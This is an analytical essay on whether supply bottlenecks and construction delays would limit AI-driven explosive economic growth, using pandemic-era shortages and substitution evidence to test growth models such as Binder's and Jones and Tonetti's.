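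Central buying didn't make scarce materials arrive on time, though. Staff at one plant making COVID-19 vaccines told GAO they were waiting four to twelve weeks for items that had usually shipped within a week. By March 2021, most of the six companies said supplies were no longer limiting them. Priority ratings were part of the reason, but suppliers had also had a year to expand. The ratings also shifted part of the shortage to other medicines, and a planner responsible for the whole economy would have to weigh those losses against the gains in vaccine production.

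Planners can also order the wrong things. American agencies placed rated orders for about 181,000 ventilators, at an average of $13,000 each, and later reduced two of the contracts because demand had fallen. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, reports more than 158,000 ventilators in the national stockpile, ten times as many as before the pandemic. Too many ventilators are much better than too few in an emergency, but a planner trying to double the economy every year would have less room for such mistakes, because unneeded machines use parts and factory time that could have gone into useful ones.

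Secrecy would be a problem wherever the planner didn't own the suppliers. Five of the vaccine companies let officials into their plants, but Pfizer, which had taken no federal development money, didn't have to. So the government knew least about production at the first company to get authorisation. It also had poor information about its own orders. Only four of the 25 rated contracts that GAO examined in 2020 were marked as rated in the federal purchasing database, and the Defense Department found that suppliers didn't always understand how to pass a rating on to their own suppliers. Better software could fix the records, but a private company could still refuse to reveal how many doses it expected to produce.

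A national planner also has no authority over suppliers abroad. Washington could order American suppliers to serve an American mask maker first, but most new meltblown lines came from Germany, where an American priority rating had no legal force. The rival American and Chinese planners in *AI 2027* would each have a strong reason to keep scarce reducers and machine tools from the other, as governments did with masks. Building a second supply at home would take longer than buying from abroad.

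## Substitution: working around a scarce input

A manufacturer that can't get a part may be able to use a different one, or change the product so that it needs fewer parts. McLaren redesigned ventilator parts that nobody could buy, and hospital staff wore industrial respirators when medical ones ran out. A scarce input limits output only to the extent that nothing can replace it, and people disagree widely about how replaceable inputs are. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this disagreement explains most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts, because economists treat production bottlenecks as a serious constraint on growth.

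### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another when their relative prices change. Suppose steel becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to aluminium, and manufacturers respond by using about 5 per cent less steel relative to aluminium. The elasticity is then 0.5. If it were zero, they would need the two metals in fixed proportions, as a car needs one windscreen and four wheels.

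Economists often assume that the elasticity stays the same however much of each input firms use. For two equally weighted inputs, this gives the formula:

Y = (½A^r + ½B^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, A and B are the amounts of the two inputs, and σ is the elasticity. All three amounts start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = 2 ÷ (1/A + 1/B)

If A rises tenfold and B stays the same, output rises to 2 ÷ 1.1, or 1.82. As A grows further, 1/A shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2, so even an unlimited supply of A can only double output. The table shows how much this depends on the elasticity.

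| Elasticity | Output if A rises 10-fold | Output if A rises 1,000-fold | Output if A falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 266 | 0.43 |

An input that can't grow puts a ceiling on output if the elasticity is below 1. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but the fixed input slows growth. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers an economy in which computers do all the cognitive work and people still do some essential physical work. If the two kinds of work have equal weight and computing power grows by 22 per cent a year, as in Bara's example, output grows by about 10 per cent a year with a fixed workforce. Above 1, producers can do without either input. At an elasticity of 2, output would fall to a quarter if B disappeared, and a shortage of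 B matters less and less as A grows.

### What happened when supplies stopped

The March 2011 earthquake in Japan stopped deliveries of many parts to American factories. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2019) uses this disruption to measure how well those factories could replace the missing parts. The earthquake had nothing to do with American demand, so if output fell at the factories that relied most on Japanese parts, the missing parts were probably the cause.

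The American subsidiaries of Japanese companies replaced very few of the missing parts, and their output fell roughly in proportion to their imports. Boehm and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between Japanese parts and parts from elsewhere at about 0.2. Between parts in general and the factory's own workers and machines, they put it close to zero, meaning that extra workers or machines could do little to make up for missing parts. These firms may have been unusually dependent on suppliers in Japan, though, and they expected deliveries to resume within months, so they had little reason to redesign anything.

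The pandemic tested substitution across a whole economy. In *Production networks and epidemic spreading*, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2020) modelled how the UK could reopen after its first lockdown. A steelworks stops without iron ore, but it can run for two months without management consultants. Many such models leave out this difference, because they assume either that an industry needs every one of its usual inputs or that it can replace them all. The research firm IHS Markit therefore asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could not do without for two months, and the UK model treated only those as essential.

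The choice greatly affected the results. Pichler and colleagues also found that reopening only a few industries could lower total output. This can happen if the reopened industries take scarce supplies from others that would have made better use of them.

In May 2020 the group predicted that British output in the second quarter would be 21.5 per cent below its level at the end of 2019. Official statistics later showed a fall of 22.1 per cent. This close match is only moderate evidence that the model treated inputs correctly, because much of the fall came directly from closed businesses and absent customers.

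Evidence from the earthquake and the lockdown suggests that a factory can do without many of its purchases for a few months but can hardly replace the essential ones. Binder's growth model assumes that all inputs are used in fixed proportions, which is probably too strict for non-essential inputs such as consulting but about right for essential ones such as gearboxes.

### Substitutes found during the pandemic

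Hospitals and laboratories found several substitutes for scarce medical goods very quickly.

| Substitute | What it added | Time to validate it |
|---|---|---|
| Decontaminated N95s | Up to 20 more uses per mask, later cut to 4 | Days in March 2020, using tests from several years earlier |
| Reusable industrial respirators | 95 per cent less use of disposable N95s within a month at one hospital group | None for the masks, which already had approval; staff needed fit tests |
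| 3D-printed test swabs | About 100,000 a day planned by one company | 22 days |
| Sixth dose from each Pfizer vial | 20 per cent more doses | Days in the United States, about three weeks in the European Union |

Battelle, a research organisation in Ohio, decontaminated used N95s with hydrogen peroxide vapour, in systems that could each treat up to 80,000 masks a day. The FDA was able to authorise the method quickly, on 28 March 2020, because Battelle had already tested it for the agency. In those tests the masks still filtered well after 50 rounds. The FDA at first allowed 20 rounds per mask but reduced this to four in January 2021. Putting a mask on and taking it off loosens the straps and spoils the fit, which filtration tests don't measure.

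Reusable respirators, which have a rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters, were a better substitute where hospitals could get them. Allegheny Health Network, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, achieved the 95 per cent reduction shown in the table by giving them to its staff.

Two companies, Puritan in Maine and Copan in northern Italy, made most of the long swabs for COVID-19 tests. Researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston screened 160 designs and 48 materials for a 3D-printed version. They tried four prototypes on 276 patients, taking a second sample from each with an ordinary swab for comparison. They had validated the first prototype 22 days after identifying the shortage. Formlabs, a maker of 3D printers, planned to print about 100,000 swabs a day, or 3 million a month. The government paid Puritan to add 20 million a month. Printing was therefore most useful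 in the weeks before Puritan could expand production.

Getting a sixth dose from each vial of Pfizer's vaccine partly moved the shortage to syringes. A diluted vial holds 2.25 millilitres and a dose is 0.3, so six doses leave 0.45 millilitres to spare. Every syringe retains a little liquid, and the sixth dose is possible only if each injection wastes less than 0.075 millilitres. Many ordinary syringes waste more, so clinics needed a special type, which soon became scarce. Pfizer began counting six doses per vial towards its contracts, and clinics with the wrong syringes could then get fewer doses than they had expected.

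All of these substitutes relied on something that already existed, such as a tested method, an approved mask or a supply of printers. Manufacturers found no comparable substitute for meltblown fabric or car chips, and those shortages ended when new machines arrived or demand fell.

### Jones and Tonetti on the tasks people still do

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same formula to all the tasks in an economy. They assume that either people or machines can do each task, and that the elasticity between tasks is 0.3. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. But as the automated tasks become cheap, the tasks people still do hold back output.

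Suppose a set of tasks accounts for a share s of all costs, and AI makes their output unlimited while everything else stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at a third of the economy. Unlimited cognitive labour would raise output by about 19 per cent at their elasticity of 0.3, by 50 per cent at 0.5, and more than threefold at 0.75. (The 19 per cent in Conversable Economist is for half of the economy, which fits an elasticity of 0.2.)

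They choose a low elasticity for two reasons. First, estimates of how easily machines replace labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model these estimates are an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks. Second, a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computing became cheaper.

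In one of their two projected cases, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth then rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than without the acceleration. In an earlier version by Jones and Tonetti, with an elasticity of 0.5, the income gain was 19 per cent.

In the other case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. It then explodes before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that machines can never do. Slides by Jones from May 2026 show a faster version in which growth reaches 13 per cent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives the date for that rate as 2040. At that rate, output would double in less than six years, compared with one year in Binder's forecast.

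An important input to these projections, the rate of past automation, is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks firms had automated in each past year, a measurement they call "heroic". Using its answers, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, this minimum falls to 0.1 points.

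The scarce input in this model is human labour, and once machines can do every task, growth explodes. The projections are therefore more informative about how long full automation will take than about what would limit growth afterwards. Bayesian Investor similarly argues that the elasticity stops mattering when people are no longer the bottleneck, and expects robots to match people at general physical work around the end of this decade, with growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

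That goes a little too far, because in a fully automated economy the elasticity would still determine how much a shortage of gearboxes reduces output. But a shortage of gearboxes, unlike a shortage of people, should last only as long as it takes to expand supply, because machines can make more gearboxes.

### The case that bottlenecks give way

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review the arguments for and against growth of 30 per cent a year and consider it "unlikely" that production bottlenecks would prevent it. They start with a rough rule based on history, which gives a 40 per cent chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They then lower that estimate after examining specific possible bottlenecks.

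Erdil and Besiroglu think output could grow about a hundredfold before running short of land or energy, even if each unit of output needed as much of both as it does today. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar power as the world uses, and buildings and roads cover less than 2% of its habitable land.

Physical capital is the harder case. They note that China has sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and at times reached 15 per cent, so explosive growth of 30 per cent would be only twice the record, with AI to help achieve it. However, China could buy advanced machinery from countries that already made it, while the world as a whole has no outside supplier. Growth of 30 per cent also means doubling every 2.6 years, and a bottleneck could easily allow that but still prevent doubling every year.

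Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how much output would rise if AI automated most tasks but not all. With a tenth of tasks left and an elasticity of 0.5, they get a hundredfold increase, whereas the formula from Jones and Tonetti gives tenfold. Their figure is higher because they let all the workers and other resources from the automated tasks move into the remaining tenth. That is reasonable if the remaining tasks need people, since a typist can retrain as an electrician in a few years. It is much less reasonable if they need a grinding machine for gearbox parts, because the freed workers can't replace the machine.

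The gain is much smaller under less favourable assumptions. With a quarter of tasks left and an elasticity of one third, output rises only eightfold, which they accept could prevent explosive growth. An eightfold rise over 30 years is about 7 per cent a year.

The two sides agree that most of the gain comes late. In the model used by Erdil and Besiroglu, a steady pace of automation produces slow growth at first and very fast growth as the last tasks are automated. Jones expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. They disagree mostly about how soon that will happen. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere, and find that growth becomes unlimited within six years. Bottlenecks don't change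 this result if automation advances fast enough.

The Industrial Revolution is the best historical example of an economy escaping its main bottleneck. Before about 1800, Britain depended on land for food, firewood and fodder for its working animals. Coal needs very little land, and the steam engine allowed coal to replace much of the wood and many of the animals. Wages then grew more in 60 years than in the previous 200. Land rents stayed almost flat even though the population grew fast, which suggests land had become much less of a constraint.

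But this substitution was slow. Steam engines were already pumping water out of British mines in the 1710s, almost a century before growth took off. The United States replaced natural rubber much faster in the Second World War, after it lost its Asian suppliers, but that still took four years.

### Two years or ten

Substitution is harder in the short run because a firm's machines, designs and certificates are specific to particular inputs. A car maker switching to a different chip has to change the circuit board, rewrite the software and test the result. Over ten years it will replace most of its models anyway, and it can design the new ones around chips that are easy to get. Customers also have time to switch to other products, and a high price gives inventors a reason to look for alternatives.

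The earthquake estimates of zero to 0.2 are therefore the best guide to essential parts in a two-year forecast, unless somebody has already tested a substitute. In a ten-year forecast, the elasticity for a single component could well be above 1. A robot maker with that much time could choose another type of gearbox, or motors strong enough to work without one. Broad categories such as labour or energy are harder to replace even over decades, so Jones and Tonetti's low elasticity may be right for tasks but much too low for reducers.

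Suppose, for illustration, that reducers make up a tenth of the cost of a robot. Denain and Rivière expect existing plans to quadruple the supply of reducers by 2030. If the supply of everything else rose 20-fold, robot output would rise about sevenfold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, and 17-fold with an elasticity of 1. The shortage of this cheap part would leave output almost two thirds lower than if reducers also rose 20-fold when the part is hard to replace, but only about 15 per cent lower when substitution is fairly easy.

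If output doubles every year, the right elasticity of substitution depends on how early a shortage is foreseen as well as on the length of the forecast. Robot makers can already see that reducers will be scarce, so they have years to design around them. But if a material unexpectedly ran short in the sixth year, when the industry was more than 30 times its original size, they would have only a few months to find a substitute before the shortage slowed the next doubling. The short-run elasticity would apply to that shortage even in a ten-year forecast.

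## How delay changes the growth rate of a self-reproducing economy

A robot maker that finds a substitute for a scarce gearbox still has to wait for new tooling, and a wait that recurs in every round of expansion lowers the growth rate. The most explicit model of this effect is *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a four-part series from 2026 by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It expresses delays as numbers, so readers can substitute their own estimates.

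### An economy with two industries

The model starts from input-output tables, the official accounts of what industries buy from one another. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder reports that in 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

A simple model of a fully automated economy has only two industries, steel and machines. Its one kind of machine can make either steel or more machines.

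| | To make 10 tonnes of steel a year | To make 1 machine a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | None | 10 tonnes |
| Machines in use | 1 | 0.5 |

Input-output tables give the figures in the first row, and companion tables of each industry's equipment give those in the second. Making one machine a year takes 1.5 machines, half a machine to build it and one to produce the steel. An economy with 150 machines can therefore use 100 for steel and 50 for building, and make 100 new machines a year. Its stock of machines grows at 100 ÷ 150, or 0.67 a year.

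No other division of the machines gives faster growth. With 75 machines in each industry, there would be enough steel for only 75 new machines a year, and the growth rate would fall to 0.5. The fastest steady growth rate possible when all output is reinvested is called the Von Neumann growth rate.

For a real economy, the same reasoning gives an equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. A gives the inputs used up per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment and buildings each industry needs. The Von Neumann rate is the value of g that solves the equation with positive output in every industry.

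These rates compound continuously because new machines immediately help make others. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate, or just over a year in the example. A rate of 0.79 a year increases output by 120 per cent in a year, rather than 79 per cent.

### What the American tables imply

The series applies this method to 398 American industries, using 2017 tables. It adds two industries that replace human workers, one making robots at $30,000 each and one running the computers that control them. The table shows how the growth rate falls as the model becomes more realistic. "Emergency" means factories run day and night, as in a war, and stop only for things like maintenance and tool changes. "Non-stop" is a theoretical maximum with no stops.

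| Included in the model | Emergency: rate per year | Doubling time in years | Non-stop: rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 | 1.38 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 | 1.26 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.6 |
| Delays | 0.59 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 | 0.57 | 1.2 |

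Consumption affects the growth rate more than delay does, and the cost of robots affects it surprisingly little. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, which still means doubling every 18 months. The result also holds outside the United States. A coarser calculation for 16 rich countries with usable data, assuming free labour and factories running as they do now, gives rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. It excludes China because the data were unreliable, but Binder expects China's rate to be somewhat higher, since its industries use more labour.

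Energy is a larger problem. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and burning enough coal to replace it would be catastrophic for the climate. Running everything on electricity from solar panels, with four hours of battery storage, would lower the 0.79 to 0.45. Even 0.45 is optimistic. A commenter pointed out, and Binder agreed, that four hours of storage isn't enough for a reliable supply.

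He thinks the true maximum is higher, because a robot economy wouldn't keep using methods designed for human workers. It could do without offices and driver's cabs, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. With these changes he estimates a rate of 1 to 2 a year. Some of the gains are guesses, because the limits on how cheaply each kind of equipment could be built are estimates by the AI model Claude, not measurements.

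### Why the first doubling is slower than the second

An economy reaches its Von Neumann rate only when its industries are in the right proportions, and today's proportions are far from those. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of American output but would make up 17 per cent in an economy growing at the Von Neumann rate. Construction would rise from under 5 per cent to almost 20 per cent, and primary metals from 0.6 per cent to 6.7 per cent.

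The two-industry economy shows why this slows the start. Suppose it has 100 machines, and 90 of them make furniture that people want to keep buying. The other ten make steel and machines, and only they multiply, at a rate of 0.67 a year. The total number of machines takes 3.6 years to double for the first time, because those ten have to become 110. The second doubling takes 1.6 years and the third 1.2. By then, furniture is a small part of the economy and hardly affects its growth.

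Binder models the same transition for the real economy, with a planner who invests as effectively as possible without letting anyone's consumption fall. He uses energy output as a measure of the whole economy, since everything needs energy. Machinery and metals double within months, but power stations need a lot of capital and already make up a large part of the economy. The next table is for an economy that invests half of its output and runs its factories day and night.

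| Delay before new capital starts work | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |

A delay of half a year adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, because the planner has to expand machine building and metals before it can build many power stations, and the delay applies at each stage. Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years.

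He also tested whether dismantling existing buildings and equipment for parts could help the economy start faster. This saved at most a few months, because much of the surplus is in housing and most of the rest is still in use. Converting car factories could still speed up robot production, as *AI 2027* and Todd expect, but would do little to increase the electricity supply.

### A formula for delay

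Suppose each unit of capital makes *a* units of new capital a year, and each new unit starts work only after a lag of T years. The capital that starts work today was made T years ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy grows at rate g, it was smaller by a factor of exp(−gT), so:

g = a·exp(−gT)

Because g is on both sides, the easiest way to solve this is to try values until the two sides match. If *a* is 0.79 and T is half a year, a growth rate of 0.59 means the economy was about 74.5 per cent of its present size half a year ago. Multiplying 0.79 by 0.745 gives about 0.59, which matches the rate we tried.

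| Lag in years | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 2.9 |

This simple formula is close to the full model, which gives 0.58 when all capital has a lag of half a year. (The 0.59 in the earlier table is the same number by coincidence. It combines shorter average lags with higher mining costs.)

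Short lags barely reduce the growth rate, but long ones largely determine it. Suppose better engineering allowed machines to make new capital ten times as fast. Without a lag, the economy would also grow ten times as fast. With a lag of half a year, its growth rate would rise only fourfold, and with a lag of two years, less than threefold. New machines would be finished sooner or in larger numbers, but the lag would still delay their use.

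Making capital 1 per cent more productive raises the growth rate by 1/(1 + gT) per cent, and cutting the lag by 1 per cent raises it by gT/(1 + gT) per cent. Cutting the lag therefore has the larger effect once gT exceeds 1. gT reaches 1 at a lag of 3.4 years if *a* is 0.79, but at 1.7 years if *a* is twice as high, so delays matter more in Binder's faster scenarios. Forethought cites the longer lag in making robots as one reason to expect an industrial explosion to be slower than the feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

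The formula also gives the delay needed to prevent explosive growth. To keep growth below 30 per cent a year, the average lag would have to exceed four years. Keeping it below 3 per cent would take a lag of more than a century. This supports the claim in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that construction delays can't reconcile full automation with the growth rates most economists expect. Consumption would shorten the lag required, however. If people consumed half of output, a lag of about 19 months would be enough to keep growth below 30 per cent.

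### The lags Binder assumes

His basic model has a lag of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. He counts only about half of construction time as lag, because builders add materials gradually. In a building that takes six months, the first steel sits idle for six months, while the last is useful almost immediately. A six-month lag therefore corresponds to about a year of construction. That estimate is cautious by his own standards, since he thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months.

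A more detailed version gives each industry its own lag. It uses the fastest demonstrated construction and manufacturing times and excludes all regulatory time and order backlogs. It keeps some unavoidable waits, such as the time concrete needs to harden. These lags reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68.

Each of these choices favours fast growth. Pandemic regulators removed most of the paperwork, but vaccine trials still needed months of follow-up. Excluding backlogs makes sense only after the first few years, once suppliers have expanded along with their customers.

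### Putting the pandemic's delays into the formula

The next calculation replaces these lags with delays from the pandemic. It is only an illustration, because each delay comes from one product but the formula applies it to everything the economy builds. The table gives two doubling times, both with *a* still at 0.79. One counts the whole delay as lag, and the other counts half of it, following Binder's rule for construction.

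| Case | Delay | Doubling time, whole delay | Doubling time, half the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaoyang's first line for mask filter fabric | 33 days | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |
| GM's ventilator plant, from first contact to full rate | About 2.5 months | 1.0 years | 0.9 years |
| BioNTech's converted vaccine factory in Marburg | Just under 5 months | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |
| Filter-fabric line ordered by an American firm | 9 months | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |
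| BioNTech's planned new factory in Singapore | About 2 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| New chip factory | About 2.5 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |

If everything took as long to build as a chip factory, a fully automated economy would still double about every two years, which is faster growth than any country has ever sustained. But over ten years, its output would grow only 30-fold, compared with about 1,600-fold with Shaoyang's delay.

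A real economy would have a mixture of delays. With a lag of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the full model gives a growth rate of 0.46 per year, or a doubling time of a year and a half.

The calculation may exaggerate the effect of delay, because some of the nine months for a filter-fabric line was time in the supplier's queue. A firm waiting in a queue has not yet tied up steel or machines, so it can use them elsewhere. The calculation may also understate the effect, because most of these projects were very small compared with the economy around them, and lead times may lengthen as projects get larger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that an AI company can rent up to $30 million of computing power with almost no wait, but that expanding much further requires new data centres and more chip factories, which take years.

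### Late parts and failed starts

One late part can keep a whole plant idle, even when the average lag is short. Suppose a plant's building and ordinary machines have a lag of six months, but one special machine, worth 5 per cent of the total, has a lag of 18. A planner who knows this can order the special machine a year before everything else. The average lag is then under seven months, and an economy of such plants doubles every 1.2 years. If the special machine is unexpectedly late, the other 95 per cent of the capital sits idle until it arrives, so the lag is 18 months for everything and the doubling time rises to 1.6 years.

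Binder's model describes a planner who knows in advance which inputs will be slow. That is reasonable for delays that recur in every round of building, since even an ordinary manager would learn to order the slow machine first. It is less reasonable for the first round, since most manufacturers in 2020 learned which parts were scarce only after they had started.

Commenters on the series raised a similar concern about computer chips. One thought that advanced chip production might be the main bottleneck, if not at the first doubling, then perhaps by the fourth. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times, but said he hadn't examined the question in detail.

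The formula partly supports him. If chip factories made up 5 per cent of all capital and had a lag of 2.5 years, while everything else had a lag of half a year, the doubling time would rise only from 1.2 to 1.3 years. But the economy would grow almost fourfold while each chip factory was being built, so the planner would have to order enough capacity for that larger economy. If the planner ordered only enough for threefold growth, chip supply would fall about a quarter short of demand, and correcting the shortage would take more than two years.

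Some new plants would also fail during commissioning. If a quarter of all plants needed an extra year before they worked, and the failures were independent, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 to 1.3 years, because the other plants would carry on growing. A failure is much more harmful if many other plants depend on the one that failed. The United States could manage without Emergent's vaccine plant in Baltimore because Pfizer and Moderna were making vaccines elsewhere, but an economy with only one good source of precision gearboxes would have no alternative.

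The model's planner also knows what every industry will need and never has to rely on prices. Real firms have to rely on them, and prices can mislead firms when new capacity takes a long time to arrive, as they did the Chinese firms that ended up with a glut of mask filter fabric in 2020. In an economy that doubled every year, each such mistake would use up capital that could have been growing. But Binder also expects prices to rise at the start of a boom and bring idle factories back into use.

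### What the averages leave out

Even input-output tables with 398 industries group very different products together. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long each industry's equipment would take to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. This takes about 29 days for machine tools and 1.6 years for electricity in an all-solar economy, so electricity looks like the tighter limit.

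The 29-day figure is an average over everything from simple lathes to the specialised machines that grind gearbox parts, and it excludes the time needed to build them. In 2020, an average for mask-making equipment would similarly have hidden the bottleneck in dies for filter fabric.

Part 4 also examines whether better technology could remove the energy limit. It describes a minimal solar power system designed to last one year instead of 25, using thin panels and very little material. With transmission over 1,000 kilometres and overnight storage, this system would take about ten days to produce the energy needed to make another. When the factories and their delays are included, it could double in about 16 days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes this as the only public example that came to mind of detailed engineering that assumes abundant AI labour.

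If such a system worked, something else would limit growth. Part 4 accepts that robots, vehicles and chips could limit growth more than energy does, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. It gives no estimate for them because they are much harder to analyse from basic physics. These products are also the most similar to those that ran short in 2020 and 2021.

### Whether it would happen

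A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood". This seems right about the model, which assumes full automation and calculates how fast an automated economy could grow if somebody wanted it to. According to the series itself, economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider explosive growth plausible but think high confidence is unwarranted.

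Binder's argument that the explosion is likely is political. He expects regulation to slow it without stopping it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be very profitable. If one American state banned the robots, firms would move to another, and if the United States banned them, China might not. A country with a two-year head start would have four times the output of its rival, so even reluctant governments would feel pressure to join in.

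Another commenter asked who would buy all the goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Other readers answered that arms races have no natural limit, and that an economy can grow by making machines that no consumer wants. The commenter agreed that this could happen but didn't think an economy that people control would normally grow this way.

Their disagreement affects the growth rate about as much as the delays do. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. In the simple formula, reinvesting only half lengthens the doubling time about as much as raising the lag from zero to two years. With both, doubling would take almost three years.

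## Which delays AI direction could shorten

People managing production during the pandemic made mistakes that better managers might have avoided. American officials passed up an offer of four nearly new mask production lines, and workers at Emergent's plant contaminated one vaccine with another. AI systems far better than people at engineering and management might not make such mistakes. The pandemic's delays could therefore reflect the limits of human organisations more than those of factories, which is probably the best objection to using them as evidence about AI-driven growth. The strength of this objection depends on how much of each delay came from thinking and deciding, since people and machines would still have to carry out even a perfect plan.

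### Four classes of delay

It helps to sort the delays by what was taking the time:

1. Finding out and designing, which includes learning what is scarce, designing the product and planning the production line.
2. Deciding and contracting, which includes budgets, negotiations and applications waiting for an official to read them.
3. Moving and building, which includes making machines, shipping and installing them, and assembling the product. Time in a supplier's queue belongs here, because the supplier's machines are busy with other orders.
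4. Waiting for a process that has its own pace, such as an immune response or the wear in a gearbox.

The table divides five projects in this way, using the dates and durations from earlier sections. The division is rough because many steps overlapped.

| Project | Finding out and designing | Deciding and contracting | Moving and building | Waiting for a process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM's ventilators, first contact to first delivery | 5 days | 3 days | 23 days | |
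| Sinopec's first filter-fabric line, from the end of January 2020 | | 25 days | 33 days | |
| Pfizer's vaccine, partnership to authorisation | 37 days | 21 days | 34 days | 177 days |
| Respirator approval at the normal pace | | 65 days | 10 days | |
| New factory for older types of chip | | | 30 months | 6 months |

GM's search for suppliers counts as finding out. Sinopec's 25 days count as deciding because BYD had already started work on its mask machines in late January, so the need was visible by then. For Pfizer, recruiting volunteers counts as moving and building, and the early trials count entirely as waiting, which overstates it a little. For respirator approval, ten days is how long the laboratory took at its emergency pace, and the rest of the normal wait counts as a queue. The six months for the chip factory are based on commissioning taking two rounds of a three-month production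 process, and the row excludes permits and choosing a site.

The next table shows how long each project would have taken if AI had eliminated the time spent finding things out and making decisions, and how long it would have taken if building had also gone twice as fast.

| Project | Actual or usual time | No time for finding out or deciding | Building also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM's ventilators | 31 days | 23 days | 12 days |
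| Sinopec's line | 58 days | 33 days | 17 days |
| Pfizer's vaccine | 269 days | 211 days | 194 days |
| Respirator approval | 75 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| Chip factory | 36 months | 36 months | 21 months |

If all the thinking had been instant, respirator approval would have been more than seven times as fast, but GM's project would have been only about a third faster and the chip factory no faster. The gains are so small partly because the emergency had already removed much of the time that AI would save. British teams, for example, had credible prototypes of new ventilators in weeks instead of years. AI would therefore speed up an ordinary project much more than these emergency ones.

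The calculation also leaves out the time that better planning and design can save in building. A planner who knew in January 2020 that filter fabric would run out could have ordered the dies used to make it before a queue formed. A good engineer can redesign a product so that it no longer needs the part that is slow to make.

### Kokotajlo's six-month conversion

Kokotajlo, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, gave a much more optimistic view in an online discussion of Todd's forecast. He assumes a superintelligence would need far less practice than people do. If it had two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics, along with the designs of today's robots, he thinks it might need only a week to plan how to refit existing factories. Carrying out the plan would take six months and raise output from 10,000 robots a year to about a million.

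This premise fits the pandemic evidence fairly well. Kokotajlo allots nearly all of the time to building, and six months is several times as long as GM needed to fit out its ventilator plant. Suppliers are the difficulty, because a million humanoids a year would need about twice as many planetary gearboxes as the world now makes. To double that supply in six months, gearbox makers would have to get their new machines within perhaps three or four months. Reicofil delivered filter-fabric lines that quickly in 2020, but only to the few customers whose orders it accepted.

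Kokotajlo's next premise is that SpaceX seems to get things done about five times as fast as Blue Origin, a rival rocket company, so bottlenecks evidently don't force every firm to go at the slower pace. He assumes that a superintelligence would be at least as far ahead of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as Musk is ahead of his typical competitors.

Gaps of this size also appeared in 2020, when Honeywell set up N95 production and Shaoyang delivered filter-fabric lines several times as fast as usual. But both firms had done such work before. An AI could quickly copy much of what they knew, but not their workshops or stocks of parts.

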